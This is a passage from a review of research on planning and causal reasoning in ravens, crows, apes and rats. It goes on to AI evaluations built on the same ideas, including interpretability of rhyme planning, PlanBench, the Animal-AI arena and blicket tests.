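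Mulcahy and Call also tried to rule out the possibility that the apes had simply learned to associate the tool with food. They rewarded apes new to the experiment for bringing back the right tool, but gave them no apparatus to use it on. These apes brought it back on only 2 of 16 occasions. Mulcahy and Call reasoned that if a reward for carrying the tool were enough, the new apes should have done as well as those that had used it. But the apes that had used the tool had also received food immediately afterwards, which could have given the tool a higher value, while the new apes had to connect the food with a choice they had made an hour earlier.

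Ravens store food but do not normally use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), taught five hand-raised ravens to drop a stone into a box to release food, to give an experimenter a token in exchange for food, or both. The birds could also handle other objects and find them useless. Later, with the box or experimenter absent, a raven chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. In two of the four tests, the tray also held a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once.

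| Test | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute delay, with food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Almost no delay, with food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise two results. Every raven chose the useful object on its first trial in each task, before it could have learned that saving the object led to a reward. The ravens also gave up the immediate food more often when the better reward would come sooner. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that this delay should have made no difference if the ravens simply liked the stone or token.

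### How a learned value can look like foresight

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied that the ravens' history of rewards could explain their choices. The stone and the token had brought the birds food, and the other objects on the tray never had. A raven could choose the object with the better record without thinking about the box or the experimenter. The long delay would not test foresight, because the raven had made its choice before the delay began.

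Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this kind of objection into a working model. The model stores one value, v, for taking a particular action in a particular situation, and another, w, for the situation or object itself. After each action, both values move towards the value of whatever comes next:

change in v = α × (u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α × (u′ + w′ − w)

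Here u′ is the inborn value of what comes next, such as food, and w′ is its learned value. The learning rate α, which Lind set to 0.2, determines how far each value moves. The second equation lets things that are not food become rewarding because they lead to food. For example, a rabbit trained with a clicker will work just to hear the click.

Suppose a raven picks up a stone, faces the box, drops the stone in and gets food. Lind gave the food a value of 6 and each action a starting value of 1. For simplicity, this example starts the learned values of objects at 0 and omits the small penalty Lind assigned to each action.

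In the first lesson, picking up the stone leads to a box with no value, so the value of picking it up falls from 1 to 0.8. Dropping the stone into the box then brings food, which raises the value of the box to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. In the second lesson, picking up the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the value of picking it up rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88. The food then raises the value of the box to 2.16, and the third lesson raises the value of picking up the stone to about 1.14. That value reaches about 3.1 after eight lessons and almost 6 after 35.

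In the model, five fruitless attempts with a useless object reduce the value of picking it up from 1 to about 0.33. The chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value. Faced with one useful object and three useless ones, a simulated raven would therefore choose correctly about 85% of the time after eight lessons and 99% of the time after 35. Lind counted at least eight lessons with the stone, and Kabadayi and Osvath gave their birds 35 with the token. The model therefore predicts success on the first trial, even though the birds had never experienced the delay.

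The model also reproduces the ravens' apparent self-control. Lind gave the small piece of food a value of 2, and with practice the value of choosing the stone soon rose above that. Without the second equation, the stone could not gain value from the box, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the food.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure. They followed the main trends in both studies, including the ravens' higher scores, which Lind attributes partly to more training and to practice with the useless objects. The simulated animals also did better when there was no delay. In the real experiment, the test without a delay came last, after the birds had collected many more rewards, and each correct choice was rewarded immediately. Kabadayi and Osvath's comparison of the two delays therefore cannot show whether the ravens' improvement came from a sense of time or from extra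 learning.

The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, and the model fitted worst for the apes that had no apparatus. Lind had to guess how much the animals valued each food and how much they had already learned. The simulations show only that associative learning could have produced the results. Lind adds that the model does not yet cover animals that store food, so it does not explain the behaviour of Raby's jays.

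*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) replies to Redshaw and colleagues and defines flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot currently perceive, in an area where it has no inborn tendency to behave that way. Lind accepts that the ravens meet this definition but points out that the learning model does too, although it cannot imagine or compare outcomes. The definition describes what an animal achieves, so meeting it does not show whether the ravens imagined using the stone.

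### Crows with more than one useful tool

Researchers can separate foresight from the value of an object by offering several tools that have all brought food before. In one study, children chose between two such objects. Those under five chose at random, even though they remembered which problem they had seen. They might have passed the usual version of the spoon test.

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, ran a stricter test on birds. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study, and Clayton, who had worked on the jays. They taught crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. Each crow then saw one of these devices, baited with food, for a minute. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it could choose one of five items: the three tools, a ball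 and a bit of apple. After another ten minutes, it could return to the device.

The crows learned this sequence with the tube, so the stick had the strongest recent link with food. In the test they saw only the platform or the dispenser, in alternation. Nine crows began training and four reached the test. A crow choosing at random would pick the right tool in two of ten trials on average. One crow chose correctly in nine trials, two did so in seven trials each, and one did so in three.

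A general preference for valuable objects cannot explain these scores, because the right tool changed from one trial to the next. The crows must have used their memory of the device. But they had already learned which tool went with which device, so remembering a platform could have made them pick a stone without thinking about going back. Boeckle and colleagues concede that they cannot completely rule out associative learning. They suggest letting the crow see someone remove or destroy the device before it chooses, since a crow that is preparing for the future should then take the apple instead of a tool.

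### Planning in a system that writes one token at a time

A language model has no hunger to set aside, so the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis does not apply to it directly. But researchers can ask whether something the model will write later affects what it writes now. A model could produce sensible text by choosing each token only to suit the text so far. Rhyming verse makes this difficult, because the last word of a line must rhyme and make sense after the words before it.

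In 2025, researchers at Anthropic investigated planning in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". They expected it to write most of the second line without considering the rhyme, then find a rhyming word at the end.

The researchers broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. That line normally ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though "green" did not rhyme.

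The active features alone would have been weak evidence of planning, since "grab it" might activate the features for "rabbit" without affecting anything else. The crow experiment leaves open a similar possibility. But Anthropic's researchers could alter the candidate word directly, and when they did, the words leading up to it changed too. This is good evidence that the model was writing towards a word it had not yet produced. However, the goal was only one line away, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

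Other models may plan less. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models of different sizes in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation led to a particular later word and shaped the text before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". Larger models did better on such simple tasks. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

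Most planning tests for language models assess only what the model writes. One task in PlanBench, a set of tests introduced by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, is to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A program checks whether the moves are legal and reach the goal. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems, but almost none when the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words and left the underlying problem the same. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the renamed ones. By late 2025, in another group's tests on a wider range of planning problems, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planning program, but GPT-5 also did worse when the names were scrambled.

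As with the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, the models seem to have relied partly on familiar material. Some of the drop after renaming may also reflect an auxiliary demand, because the model has to keep track of actions whose names suggest the wrong meanings. A conventional planning program doesn't have this difficulty because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

A correct list of moves also does not show when the model chose them. Models such as o1 write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, in which they can try a move, find that it fails and go back. They may therefore work out the plan as they write, with little of it represented inside the network beforehand. Researchers could test this with the blocks as Anthropic did with the couplet, by altering the model's representation of a later move and checking whether the earlier moves change to suit it.

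## Causal reasoning: trap tubes and stones dropped in water

Planning a series of actions requires some knowledge of what each action will do, though an animal may need very little. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, give the example of an animal that looks for food under fruit trees on windy days. It may have learned only that wind and fallen fruit go together, or it may understand that wind brings down the fruit by shaking the branches. That understanding would give it a reason to try shaking a branch when the air is still.

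Both kinds of animal would behave the same way on a windy day, so researchers look for problems on which they would behave differently. The most widely used is the trap tube.

### The trap tube

A trap tube is a transparent horizontal tube with a hole in the middle of its floor and a small closed container, the trap, under the hole. A piece of food lies inside, next to the hole, and the animal has a stick that it can push in from either end. The animal can get the food by pushing it away from the hole and out of the tube, but if it pushes from the wrong end, the food falls into the trap.

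In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli gave a trap tube to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. In 140 trials, three performed at chance and one learned to avoid the trap. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (1995), Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi found that two of five chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap.

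The successful capuchin might have understood that food falls into holes, or it might have learned a rule about where to put the stick. To find out which, the researchers turned the tube upside down, so that the trap stuck up from the roof and could not catch anything. The capuchin still avoided the trap, which seemed to show that it was following a rule.

But an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, because the food comes out whichever end it chooses. Even an animal that understands traps has no reason to drop a habit that works. Francisco Silva and two colleagues gave the problem to adult humans in 2005, and people made the same "error", as Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) note in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*. This error therefore can't be evidence that an animal lacks causal understanding.

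The opposite result is not much more informative. An animal that chooses ends at random may have stopped avoiding the trap, or the upside-down tube may have confused it.

### Removing the stick

Using a stick is an auxiliary demand because the animal has to track how the stick will move the food as well as where the food is in relation to the trap. Völter and Call (2014), in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, examined this difficulty by having apes move food through a maze of traps with either a stick or their fingers.

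Small changes to the tool can greatly affect how well animals perform. In one experiment, chimpanzees had to choose between two rakes already in position, one of which would pull food into a trap. They did no better than chance in the first ten trials. When they had a single rake and could decide where to put it, 80% raked from the correct side on their first trial.

In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed* (2009), Seed, Call and colleagues tested chimpanzees without a tool. They put the food in a box whose transparent front had finger holes too small for the food to fit through, so the chimpanzees could slide the food along with their fingers. All eight learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials. The earlier failures were evidently due largely to having to use a tool.

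An animal that already understood holes should not need 40 trials to avoid one, so it is more informative to ask what the chimpanzees had learned. The box was based on an earlier test for rooks, members of the crow family, and had one working trap, closed at the bottom by a disc, and one harmless trap. In some trials the harmless trap had a disc across the top, so the food slid over it. In others it had no disc, so the food fell through and the animal could collect it.

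After training, the researchers removed the working trap and presented both harmless ones together. In one version they blocked the ends of the tube, so the animal could get the food only by letting it fall through the open hole. In the other, food that fell through was out of reach, so the animal had to slide the food over the disc. No simple rule about the disc would work in both versions, because the animal had to move the food away from it in the first and towards it in the second. One of the seven trained rooks and one of the eight chimpanzees solved both.

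The other chimpanzees may still have learned something general. When given a new box of a different size, shape, colour and material, the experienced chimpanzees solved it quickly. All but one of the inexperienced chimpanzees failed to solve it in 150 trials.

### From the tube to the table

In 2009, Alex Taylor and colleagues tested New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, with a larger change in the task's appearance. Three of six crows learned to avoid the trap in a tube. The researchers then gave those three the trap table, a flat surface on which the crow chooses between two pieces of food, one behind a hole. The table looks nothing like a tube, but the crow again has to avoid pulling food into a hole. All three solved it. Great apes often fail to transfer the solution from tube to table when they have to use tools.

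Taylor's team tested whether these three crows were unusually good at puzzles, or whether crows avoid holes by instinct, by giving the table to eight crows that had never seen the tube. None did better than chance. If half of all crows could solve such puzzles without practice, about four of the eight should have passed. When the tube was upside down, with the hole in its roof, the three successful crows chose ends at random instead of consistently avoiding the hole.

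The same crows failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base that would trap the food. In a later review, *Folk Physics for Crows?*, Taylor (2020) argues that the crows understood that food pulled across a hole is lost, which they could see, but not that gravity makes it fall. If they had understood gravity, they should have recognised that the base mattered too. This fits the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's proposal that chimpanzees learn which events go together but never explain them by unobservable causes such as force or gravity.

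The failure of three birds on one task is weak evidence for such a general limit. The crows had spent many trials learning to avoid holes, and the new tube required them to pull food towards one.

### Stones in water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery turned the story into an experiment with four rooks in 2009. They floated a worm on water in a clear tube, out of reach, and left ten stones nearby. All four rooks dropped in stones until they could reach the worm. In further tests, the rooks came to prefer large stones to small ones, and to prefer dropping them into water rather than sawdust.

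These rooks had already learned, in another experiment, to drop stones down a tube to release food from a collapsing platform. Such experience seems to matter. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) found that crows did not use stones spontaneously but quickly learned to.

Water displacement makes a useful test because probably no animal raises water with stones in the wild, and because researchers can change one physical property at a time. Jelbert and colleagues trained six wild-caught New Caledonian crows to drop stones onto a platform, then gave them up to six water tasks in a fixed order, with 20 trials per task. The reward was meat on a floating cork. Two birds lost interest before finishing all the tasks.

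| Choice, with the better option first | Birds | Drops or choices of the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Water-filled or sand-filled tube | 6 | 76.3% |
| Sinking or floating objects | 6 | 88.0% |
| Solid or hollow objects | 5 | 89.0% |
| Narrow or wide tube, same water level | 5 | 39.3% |
| Wide tube with high water or narrow tube with low water | 4 | 86.8% |
| Connected or unconnected tube (U-tube) | 4 | 48.9% |

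The solid and hollow objects were the same size and weight, but a solid one raised the water by 7 mm and a hollow one by only 2 mm. No bird chose a hollow object first, and two birds never dropped one in.

The 39.3% for the narrow tube understates how well the crows did. One object raised the water by 8 mm in the narrow tube and 2 mm in the wide one, so a bird that started with the wide tube needed about seven drops to get the meat instead of two. Each such trial therefore added more wide-tube drops to the total than a narrow-tube trial added narrow-tube drops. The first drop in each trial is a fairer measure, and 56% of these went into the narrow tube, which is not significantly different from chance.

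The U-tube had a narrow middle tube containing the meat and a wider tube on each side. A hidden pipe under the table joined one side tube to the middle tube. Stones dropped into that side tube raised the meat, and stones dropped into the other did not. Coloured markers distinguished the two side tubes, so a crow could succeed by learning which colour worked, without knowing about the pipe. None of the four crows succeeded. Most eight-year-old children succeed, usually by learning which tube works.

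Jelbert and colleagues suggest that a basic causal understanding may have hindered the crows, since stones dropped into one body of water should not raise the level of another. Another possible explanation they mention is that a crow working with its beak close to the apparatus may have had trouble watching both the tube where the stones went in and the tube where the meat rose.

In *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014) redesigned the apparatus. Four of six crows now distinguished narrow from wide tubes, so the earlier failure did not reflect a fixed limit of the species. One of five crows solved the U-tube with the connecting pipe hidden, but none of five did with it visible, although seeing the pipe should have helped if hiding it had been the problem.

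### Understanding or trial and error

Nearly all the successful birds had many chances to learn during the test. Suppose a crow chooses at random for five trials and correctly for the next 15. On average it will score 87.5%, the same as a crow that chose correctly 87.5% of the time from the start. The usual statistical test does not distinguish between them, although only the second crow seems to have understood the problem beforehand.

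The task with unequal water levels shows how much this can matter. On the first trial, every bird dropped at least three objects into the narrow tube, where the water was too low for any number of objects to bring the meat within reach. The birds then learned to avoid that tube and finished with an average of 86.8%.

In *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, Ghirlanda and Lind (2017) reanalysed all the published experiments, which included 23,928 choices by 36 birds. They separated the birds' initial preferences from their later learning, and found strong evidence of learning in many tasks but an initial preference in only a few. They think even the initial preferences could be inborn or come from earlier training, since a crow rewarded for dropping stones may prefer whatever most resembles a stone. Lind also built the learning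 model of the ravens' apparent planning.

Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm*, looked at individual drops instead of whole trials. A trial could include as many as 17 drops, and after each one the bird could see whether the food had moved closer. In the choice between water and sand, the average odds of choosing water were 0.53 to 1 at the start, a probability of about 35%, though this was not significantly different from even odds. Each drop then multiplied the odds by about 1.04:

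odds after n drops = 0.53 × 1.04ⁿ

On this estimate, a typical bird would choose the two tubes equally often after about 16 drops, and would choose water about 85% of the time after 60. By contrast, the odds of choosing a solid object over a hollow one were 57 to 1 at the start and did not change significantly afterwards, so the birds already had this preference before the experiment.

Hennefield and colleagues also compared each drop with the one before. A bird that had just dropped a stone into water had odds of 5 to 1 of choosing water again, while a bird that had just dropped one into sand had odds of only 0.67 to 1 of switching to water. They conclude that the birds learned from success but not from failure, which would be surprising if the birds were reasoning about volume. But a bird that tends to stay at the same tube and gradually comes to prefer water would show similar odds.

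Their other main argument is that experience with one water task did not help the birds with the next, though it should have if the birds had understood a common principle. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because when the researchers left out the tasks that most birds failed, each additional task multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 1.43, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

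In the 2011 experiments, crows quickly learned to prefer large stones and water-filled tubes when these raised the food, but they did not learn to use the same objects and materials as signs of where food was hidden, although the signs were just as reliable. This difference is the best argument against trial and error alone, because both tasks should have been equally easy if only the rate of reward mattered.

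Apes show a similar difference with string. Seed and colleagues gave 12 chimpanzees and bonobos a choice between two strings tied to food, one of them broken, and eight apes learned to pull the intact one. The researchers then covered the middle of the strings with a lid and stuck an intact and a broken piece of string on top, each directly above the matching real one. None of the apes used these pieces as a guide in 100 trials.

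These results rule out a learner that treats all cues alike, but Hennefield and colleagues point out that evolution prepares animals to learn some connections more easily than others. The water tasks also give feedback after every drop, unlike a search for hidden food. In an experiment meant to address this, food moved closer to jays after each stone, in an apparatus where the stones could not have caused the movement. The jays did worse than in the water tasks, which suggests that feedback is not the whole explanation.

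Other researchers have tested the rival explanations on children. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* reports that preferences for certain objects influenced crows' choices but not children's. *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* reports that children can succeed without seeing the reward move. Ghirlanda and Lind believe that better-designed experiments could also settle the question for birds. Hennefield and colleagues doubt it, because nobody has specified what a bird with causal understanding would do differently from one that learns from feedback. Their objection is a good reason to make the theories more precise, but if a crow chose correctly from the start, with unfamiliar objects and the food out of sight, its success would still be hard to explain by feedback.

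### Predicting an effect and producing one

An animal can also show causal knowledge in how it treats its own actions. A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, but not if someone has just forced the needle down. In 2006, Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats make this kind of distinction.

In one experiment, rats learned that a light was followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by food. Later, some of them heard the tone without seeing the light, and they looked for food. A rat that thought the light caused both would have a reason to do this, since the tone suggested that the light had been on. Other rats could produce the tone by pressing a new lever. These rats looked for food less often, as they should if they understood that the lever, not the light, had caused the tone.

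Rats that pressed a lever to produce a different sound, one that had been followed directly by food in training, searched for food about as much as rats that only heard it. This suggests that pressing the lever didn't distract the rats from looking for food. The 2011 review by Seed and colleagues cites the experiment as some evidence that animals learn what causes what, especially when their own actions are involved.

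In 2014, Taylor and several colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a harder problem than the rats had faced. The crows could observe that one event led to food, but unlike the rats, they then had to invent an action to make that event happen. They failed, while two-year-old children succeeded. In National Geographic's *Intelligent crows flunk causality test but babies pass*, Taylor speculates that learning about causes by observation alone may have been one of the driving forces behind human success.

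Crows can find new ways to produce an effect they have already produced. In one experiment, crows learned to release food by pushing a platform with their beaks. When the researchers moved the platform out of reach, the crows dropped stones on it. They might have understood that the platform needed a strong enough push, or only that something had to touch it. In a later experiment, crows could choose between heavy objects, which would work, and very light ones, which would not. They showed no preference, which is the error we would expect if they understood only that something had to touch the platform.

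Yet the crows in the water tasks strongly preferred heavy, sinking objects, perhaps because they could see the result of each drop. In a 2019 study that Taylor reviews, crows worked out how heavy objects were by watching them move in a breeze. It would be misleading to say either that crows understand weight or that they don't.

The philosopher Tobias Starzak and the psychologist Russell Gray, who worked on several of the crow experiments, think the usual debate encourages this kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their complaint about the "familiar refrain" of asking whether animals have complex, human-like abilities or merely learn by association. In 2021 they proposed describing causal understanding along several dimensions, so that researchers could compare species without first deciding which ones have it.

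These experiments suggest differences between crows and rats that ranking them on a single scale would hide. Three crows applied what they had learned about a hole in a tube to a hole in a table, but crows could not work out a new action from a cause they had observed. Blaisdell's rats distinguished a tone they had produced from one they had only heard, but the experiment did not test whether they understood why objects fall. Describing each species on several dimensions can record these differences, although each entry still depends on ruling out simpler explanations for that result.

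## Physical reasoning: animal experiments rebuilt for artificial agents

A crow can take a trap-tube test because it sees the food, wants it and can pull it out. A computer program has no hunger and may have no way of moving anything. To give a program this kind of test, researchers have to provide a body, a world for the body to move in and a substitute for food.

### The arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated laboratory that provides all three. It is a fenced square arena, 40 units on each side, with realistic gravity, collisions and friction. The agent, the body a program controls, is a ball one unit wide. It can move forwards and backwards and turn, but it can't jump or hold anything. The program receives the agent's speed and an image of the view from the agent's position.

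Coloured balls take the place of food. Yellow and green balls add points, larger ones add more, and a green ball also ends the trial. Touching a red ball or a red area of floor ends the trial with a loss. The agent also loses a fraction of a point at every step, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for an animal. If a trial allows 500 steps and the agent takes 100 to reach a ball worth 1 point, it finishes with 1 − 100/500 = 0.8. Walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks serve as the apparatus. Experimenters can also simulate darkness by sending the agent a black image.

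A rat arrives at a maze already able to walk and avoid walls, but a program may have to learn even this. The designers therefore gave developers a practice arena containing all the objects, but kept the tests secret. Secrecy mattered because a program can do well on the kind of test it was trained on and still fail similar ones. In one of the designers' own experiments, a program trained on randomly generated mazes of one type solved 99% of mazes of that type but only 41% of circular mazes.

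The full set has 300 tasks, mostly adapted from animal experiments. Each comes in three versions, for a total of 900. The tasks fall into ten levels, from finding food in the open to using tools. A later paper with the same main title, *The Animal-AI Environment*, describes several of them.

In one hidden-object task, the agent sees a green ball in the middle of a red zone. The lights go out, and the ball rolls behind a wall on the left. The agent has to look behind the wall, because it fails if it heads for the place where it last saw the ball and touches the red zone. But an agent that had only learned to search behind walls whenever no ball was in view could also succeed, so success on this task alone would not show that the agent had kept track of the ball.

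In one tool task, the ball is in a red zone that the agent cannot enter, and the agent can drag it out only with a U-shaped block. Animals and infants solve similar problems by pulling a string or a hook, but the agent cannot pull. It must either turn its back on the ball and push the block, or reverse into the block while facing the ball. The block is also too large for the agent to see all at once. Human infants can pull in an object with a string at about 42 weeks, yet children aged 6 to 10 did poorly on the arena's version, which added demands that the original problem did not have.

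### The 2019 competition and the children

The designers used the secret tests in a 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, which received 61 programs. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Halfway through the competition, Beyret and colleagues put the best programs at around 40% and human performance at close to 100%.

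Results varied widely between types of task. According to the Animal-AI Olympics website, the best program passed 7 of 9 tests involving cylinders, but no program passed more than 12 of 36 tests that required a detour. The winner, Trrrrr, had received rewards in training for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps. In one test it circled on a large ramp instead of looking for a ball that had dropped into a hole. Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, also kept driving into a transparent wall when they could see a ball behind it.

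The figure for human performance was an assumption until Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game for *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 finished all 40. After excluding those who did badly on the first level, the researchers compared 52 children with 30 programs. The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the programs 34%.

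The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen program outscored a randomly chosen child, with ties counting as half. A value of 50% would mean neither group had an advantage.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Chance that the program outscored the child |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward | 43% |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get around, over or through obstacles | 3% |
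| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without entering harmful areas | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where food must be, or knock it off a ledge | 13% |
| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier tasks in unfamiliar surroundings | 10% |
| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choose the larger number of rewards | 14% |
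| 10. Causal reasoning | Use objects to obtain food | 25% |

The children and the programs did not differ significantly on the first two levels, but the children did significantly better on all the others. The programs came closer on level 10 only because it was hard for the children too.

At least six children solved each task, so none was impossible. But the children averaged 61%, so a program judged against an assumed score of 100% would have looked worse than it was. Older children did not do reliably better than younger ones. Experience with video games explained more of the variation than age did, which suggests that the controls were an auxiliary demand for the children too.

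The children also had some advantages. They could practise as often as they liked, they had twice as long for each task, and they could learn from one task to the next. They played at home without a researcher present, so some may have had help.

Comparing a program's results on similar tasks avoids most of these problems. The programs did much worse on a simple food-finding task when the walls and floor were an unfamiliar colour, although the colour didn't affect the solution. Trrrrr and ironbar each earned about 49% of the points overall but did well on different tasks. On two tasks that required waiting for a better reward, ironbar did well only when the lights stayed on, and Trrrrr only when there were periods of darkness. Darkness might explain ironbar's failure, but not why Trrrrr failed the easier version. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that each program succeeded because of some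 detail of the layout and that neither had a general ability to wait.

Training on the tests themselves did not guarantee a good score. *The Animal-AI Environment* reports that Dreamer-v3, a newer learning program, would have placed only 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition after training on one version of every task. A more basic program with the same training would have placed 61st, just behind a program that moved at random.

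### Language models at the controls

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that could process images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had no special training for the arena. Each model controlled the agent by writing short scripts with three commands. Go(10) moves the agent forward about ten units, Turn(-90) turns it 90 degrees to the left, and Think lets the model describe the image and its planned actions without affecting the arena.

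After each script, the model received one new image and the agent's remaining health, a running measure of its score. The model could submit up to 30 scripts per task. Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 12 trials per level.

The models completed some of the tasks on levels 1 and 2, succeeded occasionally on levels 5, 6 and 8, and had very little success on the rest. The children did better on every level, and the models never outscored the ten best programs from 2019. On the first three levels, the researchers also showed the models a worked example with images, to match the video the children had watched. GPT-4o improved on two levels, Gemini got worse on two, and Claude got slightly worse on one and better on another.

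Steering the agent was a different task for the models than for the children. A child could hold down an arrow key, watch the view change and let go when the ball was straight ahead. A model had to estimate an angle and a distance from a still image and write them down as numbers. If a ball is 20 units away and the angle is wrong by 10 degrees, the agent will pass about 3.5 units to one side and miss all but a very large ball. The instructions also told the models not to turn less than 25 degrees at a time, which made small corrections harder.

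The models also received no images while the agent was moving. If the ball was 90 degrees to the right and the model turned the agent 180 degrees, the ball would pass through the agent's view without appearing in an image. Such mistakes mattered more because the model was limited to 30 scripts. Keeping all 40 tasks in a model's context would have cost too much, so each model started every task afresh and could not improve with practice as the children could.

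Mecattaf and colleagues report that the agent often lined up almost correctly, narrowly missed the ball and had to turn back. They accept that on some tasks, controlling the agent may have been harder than the reasoning. The level 1 results support this, because the models did worse than the children even with no obstacles in the way. Part of the gap therefore has nothing to do with hidden objects or tools. A model that kept perfect track of a ball behind a wall could still fail to reach it, so the low scores on level 8 are weak evidence about object permanence. The researchers suggest training models on simple navigation first, or letting them control the agent one step at a time, as the programs in the competition did.

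### Newer models

Language models have improved much since 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli (2026) used a newer model to control a real mobile robot. GPT-5.1 briefly kept track of where objects were after they left the camera's view. It also drove the robot into an object and then reversed to see what had happened. GPT-5.1 had not been trained with a robot or in a simulated world, and Spinelli takes its behaviour as a sign that it has something like a model of its surroundings. However, he calls the study exploratory, and its examples of successful behaviour cannot be compared with the children's scores.

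*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested far more models but did not require them to move anything. It gave 50 models 258 experiments originally designed for people, on physical reasoning, causal learning, moral judgement and other topics. It measured how closely each model's average answers followed people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments that used text, 0.58 on those with images and 0.43 on those with video. Two halves of the same group of people matched each other at 0.92 or higher in all three formats.

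Newer and larger models matched people better, but their scores on this measure improved much more slowly than their scores in mathematics and coding. The measure is also based on similarity to people, not accuracy, so a model that predicted a collision better than people do would score lower. The low score for video suggests that models still interpret moving scenes differently from people, though it does not show how well they would act in them.

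A newer model has controlled a real robot well enough to check the effects of its own actions, but even the best models' judgements still differ considerably from people's. Neither result shows how today's models would do on the arena's 40 tasks.

### Choosing what to put on the machine

Causal reasoning can also be tested without steering. In 2000 the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects on it. They called these objects blickets. A blicket can't be identified by its appearance, only by its effect on the machine.

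*Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a common version with four objects, two of which are blickets. Under one rule, either blicket is enough to turn on the machine, and under the other, both must be present. With six possible pairs of blickets and two rules, there are 12 possible answers. Each test has only two outcomes, so three tests can distinguish at most eight possibilities, and even a perfect experimenter may need a fourth.

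The order of the tests matters less than whether they could prove a guess wrong. In an example from *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a language model puts object A on the machine and nothing happens. It adds B, and the machine turns on. This could mean that both objects are needed or that B is enough by itself. Trying A and B together again would not show which is true, so the model has to try B alone.

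*Failing to Falsify* uses choices like this to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. On each turn, the model chooses a set of objects and learns whether they turn on the machine. The researchers compare how many of its tests fit its current guess with how many do not. They look at the pattern of tests as well as the final answer, so a model that guesses correctly after a series of uninformative tests will not look like a good experimenter.

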